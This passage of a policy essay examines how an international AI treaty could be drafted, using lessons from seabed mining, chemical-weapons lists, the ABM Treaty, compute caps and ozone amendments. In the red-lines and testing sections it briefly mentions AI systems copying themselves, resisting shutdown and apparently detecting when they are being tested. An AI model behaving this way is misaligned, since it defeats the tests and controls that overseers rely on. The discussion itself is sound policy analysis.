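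Early deals can also be unwise for the people who make them. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* favours allowing some of them, because the coming years may be the last in which everyone shares the same ignorance about the future. It also warns that people may commit to terms with enormous consequences before they understand them, and suggests limits on how much anyone may stake and ways to cancel a deal that was clearly misconceived. A companion paper, Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, imagines the United States and China agreeing to share future resources under a deal enforced partly by AI. Both governments would have to sign before they could know whether that enforcement worked.

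### What a mistake costs

Saliternik and Shlomo Agon argue that early legal measures can be worthwhile even against unlikely dangers, because the stakes may be high and the time to respond short. They acknowledge the main objection that lawmakers may choose the wrong tools and waste resources on predictions that prove false.

Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *r* the chance that proof would come too late to prevent it, *H* the harm, and *C* the loss from a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. If an early rule would work, the expected loss is *prH* from waiting and (1 − *p*)*C* from acting early. With *p* at 10% and *r* at 50%, acting early is better if the harm is more than 18 times the loss from a needless rule. With *p* at the superforecasters' 0.38%, the harm has to be more than about 520 times that loss. Extinction might meet either threshold, but most other harms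 would not meet the second. Both thresholds are higher if the rule only sometimes works.

*C* also grows each year a mistaken rule stays in place. Two treaties from the same period, both about resources nobody had started to extract, show how long such a rule can last.

### Seabed mining

In 1965 the American engineer John Mero published a book about the potato-sized lumps of metal ore on the deep ocean floor. He claimed that they held vast amounts of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, and that companies could soon mine them at a profit. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, used Mero's estimates in November 1967 when he proposed that the deep seabed should belong to all humanity. The General Assembly adopted the principle in December 1970 by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. No country had mined the deep seabed yet, and even the United States voted in favour.

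Agreement became much harder once states had to turn the principle into rules. Negotiations began in 1973, while groups of mostly Western and Japanese companies were developing mining equipment. In 1978 one of these groups brought up about 800 tonnes of ore from more than 5,000 metres down. By then it was fairly clear whose companies would do the mining, and which developing countries would lose income if seabed metal pushed prices down.

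The result was Part XI of the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, which planned the new industry in detail. It created an International Seabed Authority to license mining, and a mining company called the Enterprise that the Authority would own. A company that wanted a licence had to survey two sites of equal value and let the Authority keep one. It also had to offer its technology to the Enterprise on commercial terms, and pay a million dollars a year from the start of its contract, before it had mined anything.

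Negotiators also limited production based on world demand for nickel. The limit was the growth in demand over the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If demand rose by 3% a year, seabed mines could supply about 15% of the world's nickel in their first year. The formula used a trend fitted to the previous 15 years of consumption and, for most purposes, assumed growth of at least 3% a year, even if actual demand grew more slowly.

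The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, and in July President Reagan announced that his government would not sign, because of the mining rules. Britain and West Germany did not sign either. Meanwhile metal prices fell, mines on land met the demand, and most of the companies shelved their plans.

In 1990 the UN secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal talks on changing Part XI. The talks became urgent in November 1993, when Guyana deposited the sixtieth ratification. This meant the convention would enter into force a year later with almost no industrialised countries in it, and its members would have to pay for an authority with nothing to regulate.

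The General Assembly adopted a new agreement on 28 July 1994 by 121 votes to none, with 7 abstentions. Its official purpose was to implement Part XI, but it cancelled the production limit and the duty to transfer technology. The Enterprise could begin only through joint ventures, and states no longer had to finance it. Industrialised countries gained enough votes in the Authority's council to block decisions. The Authority would grow only as its work required. The 1982 negotiators might sensibly have included that provision themselves. Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined the convention within three years.

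So it took 12 years to correct the mistake. During that time the rules probably did not prevent any mines from opening, because low prices had already made mining unprofitable. This supports the premise that early mistakes do little harm, but this one did little harm because the industry never arrived. If mining had become profitable in 1985, the same text would have restricted a working industry while the countries that owned most of the equipment stayed outside the treaty.

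One lasting drawback of agreeing early on seabed mining is that the United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. It signed the 1994 agreement that changed the convention's mining rules, but never ratified it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under a 1980 American law, including for areas that the International Seabed Authority regards as under its control. Other disputes also kept the Senate from ratifying, but opponents still raise the objections made in 1982.

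### The Moon Agreement

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was less detailed and much less successful. It calls the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, the phrase Pardo had used for the seabed. The parties promised to set up a system to govern mining when exploitation was "about to become feasible," rather than design one in advance.

That is a more modest promise than the one in Part XI and a sensible way to handle ignorance about the future, but few states accepted it. The agreement entered into force in 1984 after only five ratifications. Saudi Arabia's withdrawal, effective January 2024, left 17 parties, none of them the United States, Russia or China. The L5 Society, which wanted people to settle in space, opposed the agreement in the American Senate because it feared that the shared-heritage clause would discourage investors.

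The Outer Space Treaty has more than 110 parties. It came from the same UN committee as the Moon Agreement, 12 years earlier, and covers some of the same ground, but it mostly prohibits certain actions by states and leaves open who may profit. Comparing two treaties can't prove that this is why one succeeded, since relations between rich and poor countries had also changed. But in the seabed negotiations, too, states easily agreed on a principle and then had a long dispute over how to divide the gains.

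States that wanted lunar mining bypassed the Moon Agreement. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens rights over resources they extract in space, and in 2020 it began signing up other countries to the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that allow such extraction. Several parties to the agreement have also signed the accords.

### Obsolete treaties that stay in force

Rebecca Crootof objects in *Jurisprudential space junk* (2019) that a mistaken treaty can do harm long after everyone has stopped believing in it. She compares treaties on new technology to dead satellites, because they can become obsolete as the technology changes but remain in place and get in the way of better rules. If she is right, *C* in the calculation above includes the loss of every good rule that the old treaty obstructs.

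Treaties are hard to remove partly because of how states bargain. *Treaty Stasis*, an essay by the lawyer Brian Israel, explains that governments can seldom fix only the broken part of a treaty, because once they reopen the text, each tries to renegotiate other provisions. If only some parties accept the change, states end up with different rules, and the treaty becomes less useful to all.

The Moon Agreement only modestly supports Crootof's argument. It has so few parties that it has obstructed very little, although in 2020 President Trump still ordered American diplomats to object if anyone treated it as customary international law. Part XI is a better example, since it kept industrialised countries out of a convention that also covers shipping, fishing and borders at sea. It also shows that states can revise even a very rigid text when enough of them want to.

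One reply to Crootof is that treaties can adapt without amendment. Israel notes that when a treaty lays down general principles, lawyers can accommodate change by less formal means. But generality also has drawbacks. The Belfer Center (2025) finds that the Cold War space treaties lack detail and contain many undefined terms, and warns that private companies may miss out on investment while the law on who owns space resources remains unsettled.

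Experiments in *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2021) suggest a way to get the benefit of broad wording without the confusion. Canfil had 450 trained legal professionals write opinions on whether a rule applied to a technology, varying how new the technology was, how precise the rule was, and which answer suited the client's political interests. Trying to remove all ambiguity from a rule could make it harder to apply to something new. Some kinds of flexible wording led to disputes, but others helped the lawyers reach the same answer even when the technology was unprecedented and their incentives differed. Lawyers in an experiment have less to lose than governments, so Canfil also studied two real cases of new chemical weapons.

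von der Dunk (2025), an expert on space law, gives a reason why broad rules can last. Law regulates what people do, and technology mostly makes their actions easier, cheaper or possible for the first time. A rule about the action can then outlive the device. He makes an exception for cases where AI "fundamentally becomes involved," and it's an important one here. A rule against a government using AI to attack another country's power grid is a rule about human action. A rule against building a system that acts on its own goals is much closer to a rule about a device, and is more likely to need rewriting.

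### Which rules the argument supports

The four premises together best support measures that keep later limits possible, such as a register of AI chips. States can already see that chips may spread beyond monitoring, they could not easily reverse this, and an unnecessary register would do far less harm than an unnecessary halt. Inspections can still expose commercial and military secrets, as the MIRI researchers accept for their own plan.

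Narrow bans on actions that few governments want also pass this test. Negotiators can write them without forecasting when a capability will arrive, and a mistaken ban restricts little that anyone was planning to do. The benefit may be just as small, for the same reasons as with bans on orbital bombs.

Rules for sharing the gains of AI fit the third premise, and the 1970 seabed vote suggests that states might accept a general principle while the winners are unknown. But Part XI is a strong warning against writing detailed terms, such as production formulas and company structures, for an economy that doesn't exist yet.

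The argument for agreeing early is most disputed when it is applied to a general limit on AI capability. Unlike seabed mining in 1982, AI is already a very large industry, so a mistaken limit would start costing money at once. Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of a halt as the lost benefits of better AI, the cost to industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead and some risk of helping authoritarian governments, and they think it might have to last for decades. They would accept these drawbacks because they believe the alternative could kill everyone. For a government that shares their estimate of the danger, the first two premises are enough to justify the limit, even if it turns out to be badly drawn. A government that believes the superforecasters has much more reason to begin with the chip register.

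## Defining what is covered when the technology keeps changing

Even a register of AI chips needs a definition of an AI chip, and its drafters have to guess what chips will look like in ten years. Drafters can define what a treaty covers in four main ways. They can forbid a purpose, such as using poison as a weapon, or list the forbidden items. They can limit a measurable input to the technology, such as training compute. Or they can specify what the finished technology must not be able to do.

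The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a forbidden purpose with lists, and almost 30 years of experience with it show how differently the two age.

### Banning a purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, about a year before scientists first grew bacteria with recombinant DNA, yet its ban covers engineered germs. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), quotes the wording that makes this possible. Parties may never develop or keep germs or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production," in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." This is a general-purpose criterion, a rule that covers everything made for a forbidden purpose, even if no one has invented or listed it yet.

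The Chemical Weapons Convention uses the same kind of criterion. The text published by its oversight body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Every such chemical counts as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited" by the convention, and the types and quantities must fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A water company can therefore own tonnes of chlorine, but an army that puts it in a bomb has made a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is not on any of the convention's lists.

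A rule like this is slow to become outdated because it doesn't depend on what chemists have discovered so far. Its weakness is that inspectors can't see a purpose. They can partly infer it from quantity, since a laboratory with a gram of nerve agent can plausibly say it is testing gas masks and one with ten tonnes can't. Quantity is a poor guide for germs, because a small sample can be grown into a large stock. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for almost two decades, partly in institutes that appeared to do civilian research.

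The permitted purposes, which include law enforcement, can also cause disputes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 120 hostages died. Whether the convention allowed police to use such chemicals remained in dispute until December 2021, when a majority of the parties voted that it did not allow their use as aerosols.

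A purpose rule suits deliberate misuse of AI. A ban on using AI to design a pandemic virus would apply to any kind of AI, including kinds not yet invented. It would not cover a system that turns out to be dangerous although its developers meant it to be useful. Scher and colleagues draw this contrast in their proposed agreement, which MIRI published in November 2025. The protocol on blinding lasers could leave out accidents, but their agreement also has to stop people from creating superintelligence by accident.

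Their solution is a legal presumption by the parties that anyone who develops AI beyond the agreement's limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors therefore don't have to prove what a developer intended, but the purpose rule works only as well as the limits do.

### Lists and the Novichok agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention's three lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that states have to declare and open to inspection. They do not determine what is illegal. The OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) repeats the treaty's statement that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons." Schedule 1 lists chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for them, and the other two list chemicals that industry also needs.

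The schedules stayed the same from April 1997, when the convention entered into force, until June 2020, according to Kelle (2022) in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*. For those 23 years they omitted the Novichoks, several families of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but chose not to raise them in the negotiations, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and did not want to publicize a new class of poison to anyone who might try to make it. Russia has always denied producing Novichoks.

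In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok in Salisbury, England, to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent who had defected to Britain. He and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived in a nearby town, died that summer after spraying her wrists with the poison from a discarded perfume bottle. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

The magazine Chemistry World pointed out that the attack broke the convention even though Novichoks were not on any of its schedules. But the OPCW lacked the right to monitor who held these chemicals, down to milligram quantities, or who was acquiring the ingredients.

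Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed in October 2018 that the parties add two Novichok families to Schedule 1. Russia answered with a five-part proposal. Two parts covered some of the same chemicals, and another covered carbamates, a different class of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War. Russia dropped the fifth part, which had too little support. The parties adopted the other four parts and the Western proposal in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack in Salisbury.

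Drafters can keep a list current for longer by naming families of chemicals instead of single ones. One of the new entries fixes a chemical core and lets three attached groups vary. Counting only unbranched carbon chains, there are 11 choices for one group, 55 possible pairs for another and at least ten choices for the last, so the entry covers more than 6,000 chemicals. Another new entry covers only one. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz warned that this was a loophole, because someone could make an unlisted close relative of that chemical. They urged the parties to add the rest of its family and a similar family that was missing.

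In August 2020, two months after the updated list took effect, an attacker poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Bringing "Novichok" nerve agents under control*, the agent was apparently a Novichok with a type of chemical branch that the list's new family entries did not include.

A list also does little to expose past work, because states do not have to declare sites they have already dismantled. Costanzi and Koblentz note that in April 2018, a month after the British accusation, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute where former Soviet scientists say the Novichok work began.

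Kelle concluded that a list will always be an imperfect way to carry out a general ban, and recommended that the parties reaffirm the general-purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference. The conference ended without an agreed final document. The arrangement still held up rather well in 2018, when the list was badly out of date. Only monitoring lapsed, because the ban itself did not depend on the list.

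A list of forbidden AI methods would become outdated much faster than a list of nerve agents. It would also raise the worry that kept Western governments quiet about Novichoks, that naming the most dangerous lines of research would show people where to look. Scher and colleagues avoid both problems by listing what is allowed. Above a certain amount of compute, developers could use only training methods from an approved list, so a new method would be illegal until someone had examined it. As such a list ages, it becomes too strict instead of too lax. But a new method that made AI safer would also have to wait for approval.

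### The Soviet proposal of 1975

In September 1975 the Soviet Union asked the UN General Assembly to support a ban on all new types of weapons of mass destruction, including any that nobody had thought of yet. Its draft treaty left the parties to specify the weapons in later negotiations. A UN commission had already defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948 as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect.

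The United States, Britain and their allies objected that states cannot ban a weapon they are unable to identify. A scientist would not know which research the treaty forbade, and no inspector would know what to look for. These governments wanted to negotiate a separate agreement on each new weapon once it was clear what the weapon would be.

In 1977 the Soviet Union offered a revised draft of a ban on new weapons of mass destruction, with examples such as particle beams and the use of infrasound or electromagnetic radiation against people. This answered part of the objection, but the Western states still did not accept a general ban. In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the main elements of a narrower treaty on weapons that spread radioactive material, but the wider negotiations in Geneva never completed it. New weapons of mass destruction have stayed on the agenda there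 since.

The Western objection was too sweeping, because the Biological Weapons Convention, which had entered into force six months earlier, bans countless germs that nobody has identified. But its drafters knew how the weapons would work. Any biological weapon has to cause disease or poisoning, so a biologist can usually tell whether her research comes close to what is banned. A physicist in 1975 would have struggled to do the same with the Soviet draft, because it identified banned weapons by their scale of destruction, which is hard to judge before someone has built the weapon.

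Definitions of superintelligence are also hard to apply. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity." No one can safely test whether a system meets that definition. It describes what the agreement is meant to prevent, but developers and inspectors would need other criteria to guide their daily work.

### Agreed Statement D and "other physical principles"

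The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, had a more careful clause about future inventions. Article II defined such a defence by its function, countering missiles in flight, and then described these systems as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Negotiators on both sides knew that lasers might one day do the same job.

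They dealt with this in Agreed Statement D, which was attached to the treaty. If either side created systems "based on other physical principles" that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars, the two would discuss specific limits on them and add those limits to the treaty by amendment. Until then, neither side could deploy such a system.

The clause became important after 1983, when President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme that included weapons in space. Article V of the treaty banned the development, testing and deployment of space-based defences. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physical principles.

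The argument came from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, who read Article II as a definition of the technology of 1972. Article V's ban on space-based systems would then apply only to interceptors, launchers and radars. Lasers would fall under Statement D alone, which restricted deployment but did not mention development or testing. On the older reading, the word "currently" in Article II meant that the components listed there were examples. A laser that could shoot down missiles therefore counted as a missile defence, and Article V forbade testing it in space. Statement D added a ban on deploying new systems at fixed land sites, where the treaty allowed development and testing.

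Several American negotiators, including the head of the delegation, Gerard Smith, rejected Sofaer's reading. About a week after McFarlane's remarks, Secretary of State George Shultz said the administration considered the new reading justified but would keep the programme within the old one. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and concluded in 1987 that it did not support Sofaer's reading, and Congress then refused to pay for tests that the old reading would forbid. In 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to the old reading, which remained the American position until the United States left the treaty in 2002.

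A clause written for this situation kept its original meaning largely because Congress controlled the funding. A similar clause in an AI treaty might not have that protection, so if the treaty bans developing, testing and deploying a system, the clause should explicitly cover all three for future systems. It should also say what rule applies while the parties negotiate about the new invention.

Scher and colleagues also warn that a treaty limited to machine learning could push researchers towards new forms of AI that its wording doesn't cover. They therefore include "other search/learning methods" in their definition of a training run, and they accept that the parties would probably have to update the agreement if a truly new approach emerged.

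### Limiting compute and chips

Most AI treaty proposals use training compute to define what they cover. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training. Developers can estimate compute in advance, and frontier AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* finds the alternatives harder to use. For example, there is no standard way to measure the quality of training data, and a training method is difficult to express as a number.

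Proposed compute thresholds vary widely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would start regulation at 10^21 FLOP. Other proposals in the review would start at 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, required reports above 10^26. The highest threshold is 100,000 times the lowest, partly because a duty to report is much less restrictive than a ban.

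Miotti's draft and the MIRI agreement set the same cap but define almost everything around it differently.

| | Miotti, 2023 | Scher and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP for new models; above 10^23 for further training of models that predate the agreement |
| Oversight | Above 10^21 FLOP | Above 10^22 FLOP |
| Banned activities | Developing, deploying, transferring, possessing and using AI systems | Training |
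| Operations counted | 32-bit | 16-bit equivalents or the total in the format used, whichever is higher |
| Hardware covered | Powerful chips usable for systems above 10^21 FLOP | Groups of AI chips with more speed or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s |

The choice of which activities to ban, shown in the table, makes a large practical difference. Read literally, Miotti's draft would have outlawed AI systems that people were already using. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had probably taken more than ten times the permitted compute. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. Developers had published many of these models for anyone to download, so the MIRI agreement leaves them in use and limits further training.

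Rules for counting operations show how quickly technical wording can date. Chips can do arithmetic with numbers of different precision, and 16-bit numbers take less work than 32-bit ones. Developers were already training large models mostly in 16-bit when Miotti's draft appeared. Read strictly, the draft's definition could exclude those operations altogether, and it gives no rate for converting them. The MIRI wording closes this gap by using the higher of two counts, so a developer gains nothing by switching to a less precise format.

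Miotti's definition of hardware depends on what a chip can be used for. It will never be out of date, but it covers a great deal. A single Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, needs about 23 days to perform 10^21 operations at half its top speed with 16-bit numbers.

Scher and colleagues set numerical thresholds instead. They define an advanced chip as one made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary phones, and acknowledge that no clear line separates AI chips from the rest. The main duties in their agreement therefore depend on the size of a group of chips. A group is covered if its computing power exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, each defined as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work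 on a task together.

The memory limit is meant to make it harder to spread a secret training run over many small sites. The version of the treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website has no memory limit, and notes that 16 chips is twice the number the book called clearly safe.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Running at half their top speed with 8-bit numbers, the faster format, the chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach the cap. The two limits support each other, because anyone trying to break the cap in a reasonable time would need enough chips to attract attention.

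To train a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its training code and data in advance and get written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. The agreement's technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The body could also exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above the cap. Miotti asks less of developers between the two thresholds, requiring them only to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as outside audits and information security.

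### How fast a compute cap erodes

Because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, the parties would have to keep lowering the cap to hold the most capable legal model at the same level. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP has to fall after *t* years to

10^24 / *g*^*t*.

The table shows this for three rates of growth. The third column gives the compute that would have been needed in the year the treaty began to match a run at an unchanged 10^24 cap. The fourth gives the time 16 H100s would take to reach the lowered cap, under the MIRI researchers' assumptions about speed.

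| Efficiency growth per year | Cap needed after two years | Worth of an unchanged cap | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 × 10^24 | 81 days |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 20 days |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^21 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3 days |

In the middle row, after two years the treaty would permit models equivalent to some that the European Union's law would have placed in its highest-risk class when the treaty began. In the bottom row, the lowered cap is below the 10^22 at which the MIRI agreement starts to require any oversight. In the other rows, the lowered cap would reach 10^22 after about 4.2 years if efficiency triples annually and 2.6 years if it grows sixfold annually. The limit on chips weakens along with the cap, since a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could do in weeks or days what used to take two years.

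Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023. The study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. That interval equals an efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the yearly gain was about fourfold. An Epoch AI estimate from later that year, based on benchmark scores, was closer to sixfold, with wide error margins. A sixteenfold gain is a fast case, though some informal estimates of how quickly small models catch up with older large ones are at least that high.

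Evidence also suggests that the rate depends on model size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the innovations behind the gains between 2012 and 2023, which earlier work had put at 22,000-fold. At small scale, these innovations could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from improvements whose benefit increases as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this is right, a treaty that kept every training run small might weaken more slowly than the table suggests.

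However, METR found that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast once AI was doing much of the research. All the published estimates use data from before that speed-up.

Average rates also obscure sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Another jump of that size would require the parties to cut the cap from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 at once, and they might not learn of the discovery until well after someone had used it.

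The MIRI agreement therefore restricts research as well as compute. It would ban work that makes general AI more capable and research that would help people evade verification, while still allowing specialised systems. If such a ban halved the pace of progress, so that efficiency took two years to triple instead of one, the cap would only have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after two years. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they accept it here because a cap on compute alone would keep losing its effect. Governments would probably find a research ban much harder to accept than a compute cap, because it limits what scientists may study.

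### Compute spent after training

A cap on training also misses some of the compute that makes a model capable. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text and then improve it with further training, for example by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. This later stage can change a model's abilities by more than its share of the compute would suggest. A treaty has to say whether the stages count together, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that researchers disagree about this.

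The MIRI agreement sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate it, which is 1% of the compute used to train a 10^25 FLOP model. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. If the treaty counts only the operations used to train the small model, it leaves out most of the compute behind it.

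The compute used to run a model after training is even harder to cover. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have built models that work through a problem at length before they answer, and these usually do better with more time. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI in 2023 that on some tasks a developer can train a model with a tenth of the compute and make up for it by using ten to 100 times more on each answer. A model legally trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^25, at least on those tasks and for users who can afford the extra compute.

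Miotti's draft recognises the problem and cites new prompting techniques as one reason the thresholds will have to fall. The MIRI agreement leaves prompting and similar methods out of its definition of how developers create frontier models, because they do not change the model itself. It would still require monitoring of large groups of chips, whatever their owners use them for. Scher and colleagues concede that if a model is dangerous to run, governments will need much more invasive controls, which they see as a reason to stop before anyone trains one.

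### Red lines for capability

The most direct approach is to prohibit the dangerous ability itself. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never use it for. Nobel Peace Prize-winning journalist Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly, with signatures from more than 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates. Governments had not agreed on a binding set of red lines by late 2026.

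The call let governments choose which lines to draw but offered examples. Several concern what people decide to do with AI, such as letting it control nuclear weapons or using it for mass surveillance, and a rule based on purpose can cover those. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself to other computers without permission or continuing to run when people try to shut it down. To enforce these, someone has to test the system and decide which results break the law.

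A rule that bans a capability would keep up with progress better than a compute cap, because it applies however a developer reached that capability. But a vague rule is likely to cause disputes that are hard to settle. Miotti's draft, which also caps compute, bans artificial general intelligence and defines it as human-level performance at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks." One government could say that frontier AI already meets this definition and another that nothing will for decades, and a court could not use the definition to decide which is right.

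Developers also cannot run a precise test until there is a model to test, which may be too late if the ability is dangerous enough. Small changes in how testers word their questions can change a model's score considerably. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has said such tests cannot certify that a system is safe. Nobody can think of every harmful situation in advance, and a model that fails a task this year may succeed next year with better tools.

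Rare behaviour is also hard to rule out by testing. If a model does nothing dangerous in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the model could still misbehave once in every 1,000 uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean, realistic trials. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but developers have found that some models seem to detect when they are being tested.

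It is also unclear what a bad result should mean in law. *International Agreements on AI Safety* discusses researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer questions about dangerous biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily able to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince a policymaker, such as a controlled trial that measures whether non-experts with access to the model get further than those without it. However, such a trial is slow, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

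Miotti and his co-author Akash Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence that a system is safe before going ahead. This would solve the legal problem of inconclusive tests, because they would count against the developer. At present, though, the requirement could amount to a ban on frontier AI, because no one knows how to produce that evidence.

For now, compute works best as a first filter for deciding which models warrant expensive testing, which is how *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes its role. The filter may need more than one threshold. Biden's executive order set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because a specialised model can be dangerous with much less compute. A treaty with a single threshold would either miss such models or set the threshold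 so low that it also covered many harmless ones.

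## Updating the rules without negotiating a new treaty

If a treaty's compute cap weakens as algorithms improve, the treaty needs a procedure for lowering the cap every year or two. Governments could negotiate a new treaty each time or let an official change the number immediately. Several procedures lie between these extremes, and governments have used most of them for decades, chiefly in treaties on chemicals and shipping.

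The table orders the procedures by how much say a state has before a new rule binds it. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and creates institutions but leaves detailed duties to later protocols. Under tacit acceptance, a technical change binds every party that does not object by a deadline.

| Procedure | What makes the rule binding on a state | Example | Time from adoption to effect |
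|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Its own ratification | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 51 months |
| Protocol to a framework convention | Its own ratification | Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | 86 months |
| Ratified amendment | Its own ratification | Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, 2016 | 26 months |
| Tacit acceptance | Its silence until the deadline | Security rules for ships and ports, 2002 | 19 months |
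| Vote on an annex or schedule | A majority of the parties | Faster cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals, 1990 | 8 months |
| Decision by a secretariat | An official's signature | Emergency changes in MIRI's drafts | None, but the change lapses after 30 days |

Ratification accounts for most of the difference in speed, because a government that favours a change may still take years to put it through parliament. Binding decisions by a secretariat have hardly any precedent. The head of the World Health Organization can declare an international health emergency, but the recommendations that follow do not bind states.

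### The ozone treaties

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed its parties to research and to working out common measures "with a view to the adoption of protocols and annexes." It did not require them to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Chemists had warned since 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could thin the layer that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, but British scientists did not publish their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole until two months after the signing. Negotiators had also tried to agree on a CFC protocol and failed, so they passed a resolution that aimed for one by 1987.

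The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required industrialised countries to halve their use of five CFCs within about a decade and to stop increasing their use of three halons, chemicals used to put out fires. It entered into force on 1 January 1989.

The Montreal Protocol distinguishes adjustments from amendments. An adjustment changes the size or date of the cuts for a chemical already on the protocol's lists, or the factor that expresses how much ozone the chemical destroys. Adding a chemical to the lists requires an amendment.

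The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet. The parties then try to reach consensus. If they can't, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment. Under the original text, available online from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), those in favour also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the listed chemicals. The UN then notifies every party, and six months later the change binds all of them, including any that voted against it. In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, although they know that a vote is possible.

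An amendment also requires six months' notice and an attempt at consensus, and a two-thirds vote is again enough to adopt it, but it must then be ratified. By default, the Vienna Convention, as printed in English in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1989), requires ratification by two-thirds of the protocol's parties. The parties have required only 20 ratifications for their own amendments. Even then, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

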